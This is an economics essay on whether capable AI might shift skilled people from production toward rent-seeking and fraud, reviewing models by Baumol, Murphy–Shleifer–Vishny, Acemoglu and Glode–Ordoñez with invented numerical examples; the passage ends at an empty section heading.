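# Will capable AI draw skilled people into rent-seeking and predation?

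## Production, rent-seeking and predation: what the question asks

Economists who study the allocation of talent ask which lines of work able people go into and how their choices affect everyone else's wealth. An able person can get rich by designing a better pump, by winning a monopoly from the government, or by stealing from other people's bank accounts. Each of these takes skill, but only designing the pump adds to society's wealth. Economists have argued for decades that how talent divides among such careers depends heavily on what each one pays. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can write, program and do research may change the pay in all of them at once, which could draw skilled people toward or away from taking other people's wealth.

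The American economist William Baumol gave the idea its best-known form. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defined entrepreneurs simply as people who are ingenious in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. Nothing in that definition requires them to make anything. A new legal manoeuvre that diverts money to whoever thinks of it first counts as an innovation too. Societies differ somewhat in how many enterprising people they have, Baumol argued, but they differ much more in what those people do, because the "rules of the game" set the payoffs. The rules include laws and taxes, and also social standing, since disgrace can put people off a trade that pays well. (Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny arrived at much the same hypothesis independently and built a formal model of it.)

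One of Baumol's modern examples is antitrust law. In the United States, a firm that won an antitrust suit against a rival could collect triple damages. In Japan, a firm needed permission to sue from the Fair Trade Commission, which rarely gave it. Japanese firms sued each other much less, and Baumol doubted that national character fully explained the difference.

### Rome and China

Most of Baumol's evidence is older. In ancient Rome a man of rank could honourably grow rich from land, moneylending and public office. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, made a legitimate profit of 2.2 million sesterces during a term in the province of Cilicia, when by his own account 600,000 a year paid for a life of luxury. Commerce and industry could also make a man rich, but they lowered his standing, and freed slaves did much of that work. Baumol connected this with the Romans' apparent neglect of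 the water mill. They had it by the first century BC, but the historians he relied on found little sign of its use until the late empire, whereas mills were common along the rivers of medieval Europe.

Archaeological evidence removes much of the puzzle. Wilson's *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* reports that the number of known mill sites peaks in the second and third centuries AD, well above the early medieval figure. The older view relied on written sources, but surviving Roman literature is largely poetry, history and philosophy, which seldom mention mills. Örjan Wikander published the correction in 1984, six years before Baumol's article. Some contrast remains, because twelfth-century mills were more diversified than any before them (*The Myth of Mills*, 2025), but it is much smaller than the one Baumol set out to explain.

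His Chinese case has held up better. Imperial China kept its highest rewards for men who passed a series of examinations in the Confucian classics and took government office. Under the Song dynasty the examinations took place every three years, and only several hundred candidates nationwide passed each time. Merchants could grow rich, but the state might confiscate their wealth, and many spent their money preparing their sons for the examinations. *Farewell to confucianism* (Bai, 2019) tested the Chinese case statistically. An earlier draft of the paper cites estimates that an official under the Qing, the last dynasty, made about 5,000 taels of silver a year, much of it irregular, while an unskilled labourer in Beijing made about 33.

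Baumol wrote that such examples "hardly 'prove'" his claim. He relied on historians' books, and Rome and medieval France differed in many ways besides the rewards they offered. The argument also risks circularity, because with enough hindsight one can find a rule to fit almost any behaviour.

Bai's test avoids some of these problems. China abolished the examinations everywhere at once in 1904–05, so Bai compared prefectures (units between county and province) by how much their educated families had lost. Each prefecture had a fixed quota of passes at the lowest level, ranging from fewer than 9 per million inhabitants to about 1,700. If the examinations had been keeping able people out of modern business, the prefectures with generous quotas should have changed most after abolition, and they did. Across the draft's 262 prefectures, a quota density one standard deviation higher went with 0.23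 more new mechanised firms and 0.66 more students leaving for Japan per year. The relationship had been stable before abolition.

Prefectures with higher quotas might simply have been better connected, so Bai used an old administrative threshold. Prefectures that had paid more than 150,000 piculs in agricultural tax under the previous dynasty received higher quotas, so those just above and just below that line can be compared fairly. The result held in this comparison. The students also seem to have become abler. The average wait between arriving in Japan and entering a school fell from 4.69 years to 2.46, and it fell more for students from prefectures where quotas had been higher.

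This is good evidence that skilled people move when the reward for one career disappears. But the candidates Bai observed moved from one respectable, legal career to another. Someone who leaves an office job for fraud has to risk prison and overcome their own scruples, and Bai's candidates faced neither obstacle.

### The terms

*Production* is work whose pay comes from adding to total wealth, as when a baker turns flour into bread. *Rent-seeking* is legal effort spent on gaining a larger share of wealth that already exists. Taxi owners who lobby a city to stop issuing new licences are rent-seeking, because fares go up without the service improving. The idea goes back to Gordon Tullock in 1967. Tollison (2012) says in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that transfers turn into social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

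*Predation* is illegal taking, such as fraud, extortion or theft by hacking. Emailing a company a false invoice is predation, but selling drugs is not, because the buyer agrees to the deal. *Appropriation* means rent-seeking and predation together. *Defensive work*, such as phoning a supplier to check that an invoice is real, protects wealth against people who want to take it.

The *private return* to an activity is what it pays the person who does it, and the *social return* is what it adds to everyone's combined wealth. Suppose the false invoice brings in $10,000 for a week's work. The swindler's private return is $10,000. The company loses the same amount, so the payment adds nothing to combined wealth, and the social return is negative because society loses whatever the swindler and the clerk could have produced with their time. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*,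 used theft in this way to explain what is wrong with monopoly, arguing that the chance to make such a transfer draws resources into theft and then into protection against it. Usher (1987) divided society's loss from theft into four parts: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, whatever the thief destroys, and the deadweight loss, meaning worthwhile activity that people give up because of theft.

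Theft becomes less rewarding as more people take it up, because the easy targets run out and victims buy better locks. According to Econlib, an online economics library, people stop turning to theft when the next potential thief would do about as well by continuing to wash dishes. Pay in legal work therefore helps determine the amount of crime, even when nothing about crime itself has changed.

### Why most jobs are a mixture

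The definitions are easier to apply to activities than to occupations. A lawsuit over a defective ladder resembles rent-seeking in that it moves money from the manufacturer to the injured customer, minus two sets of legal fees, but the prospect of such suits also gives manufacturers a reason to build safer ladders. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) shows that people who sue ignore both the legal costs they impose on others and the harm their suit helps to deter. A society can therefore have too much litigation or too little, and the number of lawsuits alone is not enough to tell which.

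Finance has the same ambiguity. A trader who learns early that a company's new product has failed, and sells, gains at the expense of whoever buys the shares. But the sale also makes the price fall sooner, so other investors stop putting money into a failing project. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe trading in asset markets as a mix of fundamental and speculative motives, and note proposals both to subsidise gathering information and to tax trades based on it. China's examinations also had a productive side. Shi, an economist at Yale, finds that they drew talent away from science at the time, but that their legacy of schooling helps innovation and new businesses in China today.

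A rise in the number of lawyers or traders is weak evidence of a rise in rent-seeking. Fraud is easier to classify, but criminals try to hide it, so it is harder to count.

### Turner's farmers

In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Adair Turner (2018), a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, applied this line of thought to automation. He imagined a community of 100 farmers whose productivity doubles, so that 50 can grow the same amount of food. Of the other 50, 25 become criminals and 25 police. Everyone still works, but nobody has more to eat. Turner thought that much modern work resembles this, and listed cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, divorce lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who check their returns, lobbyists, and much of financial trading. He called such work "zero-sum" because more skill on one side only cancels skill on the other. The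 label is broader than appropriation, since it also covers defensive work and some activities that Turner admired, such as campaigning for a good cause.

Turner argues that automation could push people into these jobs in particular because people want only so much bread, while there is no natural limit to how much effort goes into winning. A warehouse employs fewer people if machines halve the labour it needs, but if AI finds legal precedents faster, each side in a lawsuit can look for more of them to outdo the other. Top lawyers may keep their jobs and incomes even if junior staff lose theirs. Turner concluded that zero-sum work could be a very rational choice for talented people because it is well paid and less exposed to automation.

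This argument has only a little data behind it. In *The Zero-Sum Economy*, republished by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Turner pointed out that finance and business services had grown from 15% to 18% of US jobs in 20 years, and that management and administrative jobs accounted for 30% of all pay. As Turner acknowledged, those categories include plenty of productive work. The figures also don't show that automation caused the growth. The part about lawyers assumes that people will keep supplying the judgment while software does the searching. If software supplies the judgment too, legal contests can escalate with fewer lawyers.

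### Four ways AI could matter

Turner's farmers leave the land because their labor is no longer needed there. AI could change what skilled people do in the same way, and in at least three others.

AI can raise the payoff from both taking and producing. A swindler who could write convincingly in one language can now do it in many and reach more victims in a day, which makes appropriation more attractive. The same tools also encourage productive work by letting an honest programmer finish more software, though a richer society also gives people more to steal.

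Another mechanism is *displacement*, in which AI lowers the legal pay or job chances of skilled people, so that taking can become the better option even if it pays no more than before. Baumol describes how mercenary companies facing unemployment between fourteenth-century wars devised their own military ventures at the public's expense. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, ends by raising a similar concern about software developers and mass layoffs. Displacement does not determine where people go next. Some will find other productive work, and some will go into defence.

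*Substitution* means that AI does the skilled part of a task, so the task needs fewer skilled people. A gang that used to need a programmer can have AI write the code, and a litigant can have AI draft the complaint. This pushes skilled people out of appropriation, because their skill is worth less there. It also lets people without that skill take part, so the total amount of appropriation may well rise. Displacement and substitution can affect the same person, since software that makes a programmer redundant at a bank may also make programmers redundant in a fraud gang.

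### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The question of whether AI leads to "more crime" can refer to the amount of predation, the number of people engaged in it, or the share of those people who are skilled. An invented example shows that these can move in different directions. Suppose a city has 20 fraud crews, each with two skilled members who write the software and scripts and three unskilled members who make the calls. Each crew steals $500,000 a year. AI then does most of the writing, so one skilled person can support nine callers, and each crew of this new kind steals $1.2 million a year. The table shows the city before the change, and afterwards with either 15 or 60 of the new crews.

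| | Before AI | After AI, 15 crews | After AI, 60 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings per year | $10 million | $18 million | $72 million |
| People in fraud | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| Skilled share | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Skilled people in fraud | 40 | 15 | 60 |

With 15 crews, fraud has risen by 80% and employs 50% more people, but the skilled share has fallen from 40% to 10%, and 25 skilled people have left fraud. A newspaper that looked only at the losses might report that skilled people were moving into crime. With 60 crews, the skilled share is also 10%, but more skilled people work in fraud than before AI. The number of skilled people in fraud, shown in the last row, matters most for Baumol's concern because it counts the people whose abilities production has lost.

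Different kinds of evidence bear on different rows. Records of losses show how much money was taken, but seldom who took it. Arrest and conviction figures count people, but only those the police catch. Job advertisements on criminal forums give some idea of which skills gangs want to hire, but not how many people answer. A rise in any row doesn't prove that anyone has switched careers. As Baumol noted of entrepreneurs, when the rules change, the people suited to the old rules may drop out while quite different people start up under the new ones.

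## Models of how able people choose between producing and taking

Average pay in a line of work is a poor guide to whether the ablest people will enter it, because they care about what it pays people like them. The model in Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) centres on where a little extra ability raises income most. A great all-round athlete, they point out, would do better as the tenth-best tennis player than as the best volleyball player, since far more people pay to watch tennis. The return to ability depends on the size of the market and on how much of it one person can serve. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can sell the same idea repeatedly. Pay contracts matter too, because an inventor whose rivals may freely copy the idea keeps little of its value.

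A great singer will probably become a singer no matter what other careers pay. But many people have more general talents, such as intelligence or energy, and could succeed as founders, lawyers, officials or speculators. The French chemist Lavoisier, for instance, worked mainly as a tax collector.

### How far ability stretches

Suppose a shop owner's staff produce goods worth $1,000 a day and cost $800 in wages, which leaves the owner $200. An owner who is twice as able gets $2,000 of goods from the same staff, still pays $800, and keeps $1,200, six times as much. An employee who is twice as able earns only twice the wage. The abler owner will also hire more people, which widens the gap further. Murphy and colleagues write the owner's profit as *sAF(H) − wH*, where *A* is the owner's ability, *s* is the technology available to everyone, *H* is the combined ability of the staff, *F(H)* is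 what such a staff can produce, and *w* is the wage per unit of ability. In their model, people above a certain ability run firms, and everyone else works for them.

In this model, each generation starts with methods copied from the previous generation's most able business owner, so the growth rate depends on that person's ability.

Murphy and colleagues then extend their model so that people can live by taking other people's profits. They call this rent-seeking and include theft and bribery, so the model covers appropriation as a whole. Takers seize a fixed fraction of all profits and divide it among themselves according to their ability and the size of their staff. The most able people choose the activity in which they can run a larger operation before extra staff stop adding much. If that activity is production, the next most able group become takers. Society loses what they and their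 staff would have produced, but the economy grows as fast as before. If it is taking, the most able people become takers, the production methods that everyone copies are worse, and growth is permanently slower.

When takers can seize a larger fraction of profits, more people become takers, but those who switch were already close to indifferent between producing and taking. The most able people choose the same activity as before.

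In this model, nobody would switch careers if AI made every taker twice as effective. Takers compete for shares of a fixed fraction of what others make, so each taker's share would stay the same. Doubling the productivity of every business wouldn't move anyone either, because profits, wages and the takers' haul would all double. AI changes the outcome only if it lets takers seize a larger fraction of what others make, or if the scale at which one able person can operate grows more in one activity than in the other. It is hard to predict where that scale will grow more, because AI may let one swindler hold thousands of conversations at once, but it may also let one founder run a company with hardly any staff.

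Murphy and colleagues thought it implausible that better technology in a field would not affect who enters it, so they added a version of their model in which it does. In this version, a field has a limited number of places and new technology makes ability more productive there. The most able people gain the most from those places, so they bid the most for them. Murphy and colleagues suggested this might explain the rapid progress of American financial services in the 1980s, after deregulation.

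They also gave reasons why able people so often choose taking over producing. Takers can target all of a country's existing wealth, whereas a founder usually captures part of one market for a while. New products also sell best when incomes are rising, so taking is especially attractive in a rich country that grows slowly. If AI speeds up growth, the same logic should make founding a company more attractive. For the United States, they considered pay contracts the most important reason. An employer can easily see and reward a trader's profits, but struggles to tell which engineer in a large manufacturing team deserves the credit. AI could narrow that difference if it lets an engineer build and sell a product without a large team.

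### Engineers and lawyers

Murphy and colleagues used the share of university students taking engineering in 1970 as a measure of talent going into production, and the share taking law as a measure of talent going into rent-seeking. They compared these shares with each country's growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985. They did this for 91 countries, and again for the 55 that had more than 10,000 students, partly because small countries send many students abroad.

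The table shows how much faster or slower a country grew, in percentage points a year, if its share of engineering or law students was ten points higher, an increase that would roughly double the average share. Standard errors are in brackets. By a common rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

| | 91 countries | 55 countries |
|---|---|---|
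| Engineering, controlling for 1960 income | +0.54 (0.27) | +1.25 (0.37) |
| Law, controlling for 1960 income | −0.31 (0.25) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| Engineering, with all controls | −0.10 (0.23) | +0.54 (0.34) |
| Law, with all controls | −0.24 (0.20) | −0.78 (0.40) |

The further controls are investment, primary schooling, government spending, and revolutions and coups. The coefficient on engineering is statistically significant in both samples before these controls are added, and in neither afterward. The coefficient on law is always negative but comes close to significance only once, in the smaller sample with all the controls, where it is 1.95 times its standard error. Policy writers cite that estimate the most. Mercatus Center's *Corporate Welfare*, for example, cites it as 0.78 points of slower growth.

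The results support the theory only weakly. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, and in the full sample those differences account for all of engineering's apparent benefit. Murphy and colleagues admitted that "some countries just do things right". Causation may also run the other way, since students have more reason to study engineering in a country that is already industrialising. Using enrolments from the start of the period reduces this problem only slightly, because students choose their subjects with future jobs in mind. Magee, Brock and Young had earlier used different data and found slower growth in countries with more lawyers, but their sample included only 35 countries.

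Law degrees are also a poor measure of rent-seeking. Lawyers do different work in different countries, and some of it, such as writing contracts that investors can rely on, helps production. Enrolment figures also show only how many people study law, while the theory is about where the ablest people go, and a country with few law students could still have its ablest people among them. Bai's study of the Chinese examinations is much better evidence that people respond to rewards.

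### A worked example

In an invented example of how AI could change the choice, production pays 100*a* and taking pays 60*a*², where *a* is a person's ability and the average is 1. An average person would earn 100 from production and 60 from taking, while someone of ability 2 would earn 200 from production and 240 from taking. The two pay the same when *a* = 1.67, and everyone above that level takes. If ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, that is 1.3% of people.

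If AI cuts production pay by 30%, to 70*a*, the threshold falls to 70/60, or 1.17. Someone of ability 1.4 used to earn 140 from production and could have earned about 118 from taking. Production now pays that person only 98, so they switch. Taking pays the same as before, but the share of takers rises from 1.3% to 29% because the threshold has moved from the tail of the bell curve toward the middle, where there are more people. The new takers are less able than those who were taking before.

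| | Production pays | Taking pays | Who takes | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100*a* | 60*a*² | ability above 1.67 | 1.3% |
| AI cuts production pay by 30% | 70*a* | 60*a*² | ability above 1.17 | 29% |
| The same cut, with a deterrent worth 50 | 70*a* | 60*a*² − 50 | ability above 1.67 | 1.3% |
| AI doubles pay in both | 200*a* | 120*a*² | ability above 1.67 | 1.3% |
| AI evens out ability in taking | 100*a* | 60*a* | nobody | 0% |
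| AI evens it out and doubles the pay | 100*a* | 120*a* | everybody | 100% |

The third row adds a deterrent, such as the risk of prison or a dislike of stealing, that people count as a loss of 50, or half an average income. With these numbers, the deterrent cancels the whole effect of the pay cut. The example is therefore little help in estimating how many people would switch, because nobody knows how large the deterrent is for the average programmer.

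The last two rows concern substitution, where AI does the skilled part of the work. When taking pays 60*a*, an able swindler has no special advantage and production pays everyone more, so able people who were taking go back to production. But evening out ability protects society only if the pay in taking stays low. If that pay also doubles, taking becomes the better choice for everyone.

### What AI might do to the level of legal pay

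The example assumes that AI lowers pay for lawful work, even though new technology usually makes a country richer and might be expected to raise wages. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008; final version 2011) explains how wages can fall while the economy grows. It starts from standard models of international trade, in which industries differ in how much labour they use for each unit of capital.

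Suppose a weaving mill employs ten workers for every $1 million of equipment, and an oil refinery employs two. When the oil price rises, investors move money from mills to refineries. Each $1 million that moves releases ten workers and creates jobs for two. The other eight find work only if wages fall far enough for employers to want more staff. Lower wages make taking more tempting, and the country is also richer, so there is more to take. Growth in weaving would have the opposite effect. These results require taking to be more labour-intensive than the average productive industry, according to an earlier version of *Workers, Warriors and Criminals*.

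Like the refinery, a data centre costs a great deal and employs few people. If AI also replaces office workers rather than making them more valuable, growth driven by AI could lower their pay in much the same way. Whether AI replaces them is an empirical question outside the model.

The condition about labour is more doubtful. Lower wages help a fraud that needs a room full of callers and little equipment. But if AI writes the messages and speaks on the phone, the fraud mainly needs computing, and lower wages hardly help. The prediction could even reverse if a boom in AI raises the price of the computing that swindlers need. The model therefore fits best while AI is lowering office wages and fraud still needs many people. It also treats all labour as alike, so it can predict an increase in taking but not whether skilled people will do it.

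### What AI might do to the return to ability

When skilled people choose an occupation, average pay may matter less than the return to ability, which is how much more an able person earns than an average one in the same line of work. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that AI can raise or reduce this return, depending on what the AI can do on its own.

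In their model, people have the same amount of time but different amounts of knowledge. Their work involves problems of varying difficulty. Less knowledgeable people try to solve a problem first and, if they fail, take it to someone who knows more, whose time is expensive. A law firm works roughly this way when a junior takes hard questions to a partner. Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge, and assume computing is plentiful compared with human time.

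If the AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because they can solve harder problems without waiting for an expert and the AI doesn't compete for their jobs. Experts' advice becomes less valuable because the AI competes with it, so the return to ability falls.

If the AI can work alone but has only about as much knowledge as a junior, the results reverse and the return to ability rises. Experts can use it for routine tasks and share their knowledge with it with little effort. Juniors compete with it for jobs and lose their best advisers, who are busy supporting the AI.

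An AI that can work alone and knows as much as an expert helps the least knowledgeable people by giving them cheap advice, and the most knowledgeable by taking over their routine work. The weakest human advisers lose that role and go back to routine tasks.

Ide and Talamàs use these results to reconcile two sets of findings. In experiments, AI tends to help the weakest workers most, as in the advice-only version, while companies tend to report that AI complements their skilled staff and replaces others, as in the junior-level version. They also cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, in which automated document review had freed juniors for legal analysis and client work. That suggests juniors can gain too, though Ide and Talamàs describe such evidence as anecdotal.

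In the worked example, suppose advice-only AI compresses production pay to 60 + 40*a*. The average person still earns 100, but someone of ability 1.5 earns 120 instead of 150. The ability threshold for taking falls from 1.67 to 1.39, and about 10% of people now take, up from 1.3%, even though average pay hasn't fallen. If production pay instead becomes 80*a*², the average person earns only 80, but someone of ability 1.5 earns 180. Taking still pays 60*a*², which is less at every level of ability, so nobody takes. In this example, AI is more likely to push able people toward taking if it narrows pay differences among producers than if it widens them.

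All of this holds the pay in taking fixed, which is unrealistic because swindlers can use AI too. An AI assistant that helps a weak lawyer more than a strong one may do the same for swindlers. The effect on able people's choices therefore depends on whether AI compresses pay differences more in production or in taking, but Ide and Talamàs do not model taking. They do find that rules limiting AI to an advisory role reduce total output and favour the least knowledgeable. Since honest companies would obey such rules and criminals would not, pay differences could narrow in lawful work while widening in fraud, the combination most likely to draw able people into fraud.

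### When the number of takers matters

In the last row of the worked example everybody takes, which is impossible because somebody has to produce what others take. The return to taking must therefore depend on how many people do it. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) dealt with this in a second, simpler model. *Beyond Rosenstein-Rodan* (Hoff, 2000) describes that model as a farm economy in which people can grow a cash crop, which takers can seize, grow a subsistence crop, which is safe but worth less, or become takers themselves.

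The cash crop is worth α, the safe crop is worth γ, and one taker can seize at most β. Suppose α is 10 and γ is 4. A cash farmer who keeps less than 4 will switch to the safe crop, so takers can get at most 6 from each cash farmer. The outcome then depends on β.

If β is 3, a taker earns less than a farmer who grows the safe crop, so nobody takes. Everyone grows the cash crop and earns 10.

If β is 6, two outcomes can last. In the first, everyone farms and earns 10. A lone taker would earn only 6, so nobody starts taking. In the second, there are three takers for every two cash farmers. Each farmer loses 6 and keeps 4, and the three takers split the 12 they seize, so they also get 4 each. No one can earn more by switching. The land and the farmers' skills are the same as in the first outcome, but income is 60% lower.

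If β is 12, a lone taker earns more than an honest farmer, so people leave farming until everyone earns 4, which is the bad outcome. With these numbers, only the good outcome is possible when β is below 4, only the bad one is possible when β is above 10, and either is possible in between.

When β is between 4 and 10, there is also a tipping point at which farmers and takers earn the same. If β is 6, the tipping point is 40% takers, where both groups get 6 on average. Below 40%, farming pays better and takers return to it. Above 40%, taking pays better and more farmers give up farming. If AI raises β from 6 to 8, a society where everyone farms does not visibly change, because 8 is still less than the 10 each farmer earns. But the tipping point falls to 20%, so a smaller shock would be enough to make farmers start switching to taking. Steady crime figures in such a society would therefore not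 prove that AI had left it as safe as before.

Recovery is harder than decline. Suppose AI pushes β up to 12, society slides into the bad outcome, and better security later brings β down to 5. Although a β of 5 is low enough to keep an honest society honest, this society stays in the bad outcome because takers still earn 4 and anyone who grows the cash crop still keeps only 4. It recovers only if β falls below 4. According to the progress.org wiki's summary, *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (2026), Murphy and colleagues concluded that minor improvements in property rights would not be enough to escape the bad outcome. The summary also lists reasons why taking can become more attractive as it spreads: each further lawsuit costs little once a legal code exists, people who face attack hire help of their own, and takers are safer when there are more of them.

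The model leaves out much that matters in a rich country, including police who respond to a rise in crime. It describes places where property is so insecure that more than half the population might live by taking. It assumes everyone is equally able, so it cannot be used to predict whether the takers would be skilled. Nobody has measured α, β and γ for an economy with AI, so such an economy may be far from the tipping point.

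### How past choices shape later rewards

The farmers in this model can change their work at any time, but many careers are harder to leave. In *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, Acemoglu (1995) worked out what happens if people choose a career once, for life.

Business owners in Acemoglu's model first decide how much to invest, and then may meet a taker, such as a customs officer who wants a bribe. The chance of meeting one equals the share of takers in the population, *p*. An owner who meets one keeps only a fraction *q* of the firm's product, so the expected fraction is 1 − *p* + *pq*. If 30% of people are takers and owners keep half of their product when they meet one, they can expect to keep 85%. Owners invest less because they expect to lose part of their product, which leaves less for takers to seize. More taking therefore makes everyone poorer, including the takers.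 But over some range of *p*, it reduces owners' incomes faster than takers' incomes, so the economy again has two possible outcomes, one good and one bad.

People choose a career only once, so the number of takers changes slowly, as old ones die and young people make their choice. Young people decide based on how many takers there are and what they expect later generations to do. If one generation contains enough takers, business pays so badly that the next generation also chooses taking, and the economy drifts toward the bad outcome even though nothing else about it has changed. A temporary shock that draws enough people into taking can therefore do lasting damage.

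For AI, this would mean that a few bad years for young programmers could have effects long after hiring recovered, depending on how permanent their choice of work is. A programmer who commits fraud for a year and then gets an honest job has done harm, but hasn't changed the rewards that the next generation will face. One who gets a criminal record may be unable to return to honest work. Acemoglu's model assumes the choice is permanent, so it probably overstates the danger from part-time or short-lived crime.

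Acemoglu also considered what happens when people differ in ability. The trap is more likely if many people could plausibly do either kind of work. Substitution could create more such people, since AI gives someone without technical skills the means to commit a technical fraud. The same tools might also make that person a passable programmer, which would draw them toward productive work.

Politics can make it harder for an economy to escape a high level of taking. Suppose citizens vote on whether to pay for a larger police force to catch takers. The proposal passes only if takers are a minority. Existing takers would like fewer rivals, so they might support a police force that went after only newcomers, but Acemoglu thought this would be hard to arrange.

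Baumol treated a society's respect for different occupations as one of the rules that guide people's career choices. Acemoglu argued that those choices also affect how much respect each occupation gets. Young people learn from the role models around them, and people committed to a career don't like to think badly of it. Fraud might therefore carry less stigma where more people commit it.

The evidence for this is thin. Acemoglu relied on the historian Henri Pirenne, who held that the arrival of Islam in the Mediterranean in the eighth century cut off much of Europe's sea trade. Merchants largely disappeared and opinion turned against them, except in towns such as Venice that went on trading. When trade revived, so did respect for merchants. Here the change in work seems to have come before the change in attitudes. But this is one example, and Acemoglu warned that drawing causes from such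 episodes is "full of pitfalls". Baumol's and Acemoglu's accounts are hard to tell apart in most historical records, because both predict that merchants will be honoured wherever there are many of them.

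## A model in which technology improves both producing and taking

In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's main model, new technology helps producers but not takers. AI will probably help both, because software that can draft a contract can also draft a lawsuit or a false invoice. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, by Vincent Glode and Guillermo Ordoñez (2025), models a technology that improves both activities. In that model, effort shifts toward taking, even if the technology helps production far more.

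Glode and Ordoñez model how firms use their resources, not which careers people choose, so their model doesn't cover someone who quits to join a fraud gang. They suggest thinking of the resources as a workforce, which each firm divides between creating wealth and taking part of what a rival creates. If a company moves an engineer from designing products to looking for loopholes in a rival's patents, production loses that engineer's ability, even though the engineer still works for the same company.

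### Why better production does not protect production

Each firm has *b* units of resources and spends *s* of them on creating and *x* on taking. It creates output worth φy·y(s), where φy is the quality of the technology for creating and y(s) is a curve that rises with effort but gradually flattens. It also captures a fraction φa·a(x) of its rival's output, where φa is the quality of the technology for taking. With capital letters for the rival's choices, the firm's profit is

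φy·y(s)·[1 − φa·a(X)] + φy·y(S)·φa·a(x)

The first part is what the firm keeps of its own output, and the second is what it takes from the rival. The firm has found its best split when one more unit of effort would bring in the same amount in either activity. If y′ and a′ stand for what one more unit adds to each curve, that means

φy·y′(s)·[1 − φa·a(X)] = φy·y(S)·φa·a′(x)

Both sides contain φy, so it cancels. But φa does not cancel, because a higher φa lowers the left side and raises the right.

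In an invented example, two software companies each make $2,000 a day and each lose 20% of it to the other's patent lawsuits. One more engineer would add $100 of output, of which the company would keep $80. One more lawyer would win a further 4% of the rival's $2,000, which is also $80, so neither company has a reason to change its mix of engineers and lawyers. If AI doubles both companies' output, an extra engineer is worth $160 and an extra lawyer, who wins 4% of $4,000, is worth the same, so the mix does not change.

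If AI also makes lawsuits 50% more effective, each company loses 30% of its output. An extra engineer is then worth only $140, while an extra lawyer wins 6% of $4,000, or $240. Although AI has improved engineering by 100% and litigation by only 50%, the companies replace engineers with lawyers until the easy claims run out and an extra engineer and an extra lawyer are worth the same again.

This result depends on the technology reaching everyone. If only one company gets better at producing, it moves people into producing, because its rival is no richer than before and so there is no more to gain by taking from it. The rival has more reason to take, because its target is now richer. Companies that adopt AI early may therefore put more of their effort into producing than they will once their competitors catch up.

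As long as the curves flatten, this model has only one outcome in which both firms behave alike, whereas the farm economy in the previous section could settle into either a good or a bad outcome. This model has no tipping point, and if φa fell back, resources would return to production.

### Working through the numbers

Glode and Ordoñez illustrate the model with y(s) = s/(1 + s), a(x) = x/(1 + x) and 25 units of resources. Putting these into the condition above and clearing the fractions gives

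(1 + x)² − φa·x(1 + x) = φa·(25 − x)(26 − x)

which rearranges to

(1 − 2φa)x² + (2 + 50φa)x + 1 − 650φa = 0

When φa is 0.5, the squared term disappears and 27x = 324, so each firm spends 12 of its 25 units on taking. The equation gives 5.58 units when φa is 0.1 and 20.80 when it is 1. The last two columns of the table assume that the technology for creating improves as much as the technology for taking (φy = φa).

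| φa | Resources spent on taking | Output each firm loses to its rival | Output | Output if nobody could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 8% | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 46% | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| 0.95 | 76% | 90% | 0.813 | 0.913 |
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 0.808 | 0.962 |

Output falls between the last two rows even though the technology improves. It first rises to about 0.817, when both parameters are near 0.97. After that, so few resources remain in production that making them more productive doesn't make up for losing more of them.

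This is the model's most striking result, but it matters little for a modern economy because it appears only when firms lose more than 90% of their output to each other. It also depends on the choice of 25 units of effort. With the curve s/(1 + s), the first unit produces half of the maximum possible output and the 25th adds almost nothing, so firms give up very little by using their later units to take. When φa is 0.5, firms with 5 units use 40% of them for taking, and firms with a single unit use none of it. With 5 units, output also keeps rising all the way to φy = φa = 1.

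The direction of the shift is more robust. Glode and Ordoñez's 2022 draft shows that φy still cancels out when each firm has several rivals. For a standard family of production curves, it also cancels out when technology makes each unit of resources go further instead of multiplying output. The pattern is similar in the draft's example where φy rises only from 0.5 to 1 while φa rises from 0 to 1.

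Society can become much richer even as more of its resources go to taking. Suppose AI makes firms ten times better at creating and raises φa only from 0.5 to 0.6. The share of resources used for taking rises from 48% to 53%, but output still grows to 9.9 times its earlier level. That is less than 1% below what it would have been if the split had stayed the same.

Taking also changes what firms pay for resources, including skilled staff. When some staff move into taking, each person left in production adds more, which raises pay. But producers also keep less of what they make, which lowers it. With φa at 0.1, firms pay 48% more for a unit of resources than they would if nobody could take. The premium is 86% at 0.5 and 15% at 1. Because producing and taking compete for the same people, high pay for a skill does not show that people with it produce a lot.

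### When loot is a fixed sum

In the main model, better technology for creating doesn't change the share of resources firms spend on taking, because loot grows exactly as fast as the victim's output. A thief who gets the same amount from rich and poor victims gains nothing when they become more productive. Glode and Ordoñez acknowledge this in a footnote, with a profit formula that reverses their result, in which a firm earns its whole output, plus an amount it takes, minus an amount its rival takes. With the same curves and 25 units, firms then spend half their resources on taking if the two technologies are equally good, but 32% if the technology for creating is four times better.

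*Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* resembles the case in the footnote, because a taker in its model can seize only a fixed amount, so a better cash crop makes farming more attractive relative to taking.

Some real appropriation takes a share of the victim's wealth, and some takes a fixed amount. An extortionist who sets the ransom according to the victim's revenue takes a share, while someone selling fake concert tickets gets the price of a ticket however rich the buyer is. A lawsuit can do either. A claim larger than the defendant can pay takes more from a richer defendant, but a $5,000 claim takes the same amount from any defendant who can pay it. If AI makes the economy much richer, the model gives more reason to worry about extortion than about fake tickets.

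### Unequal firms and punishment

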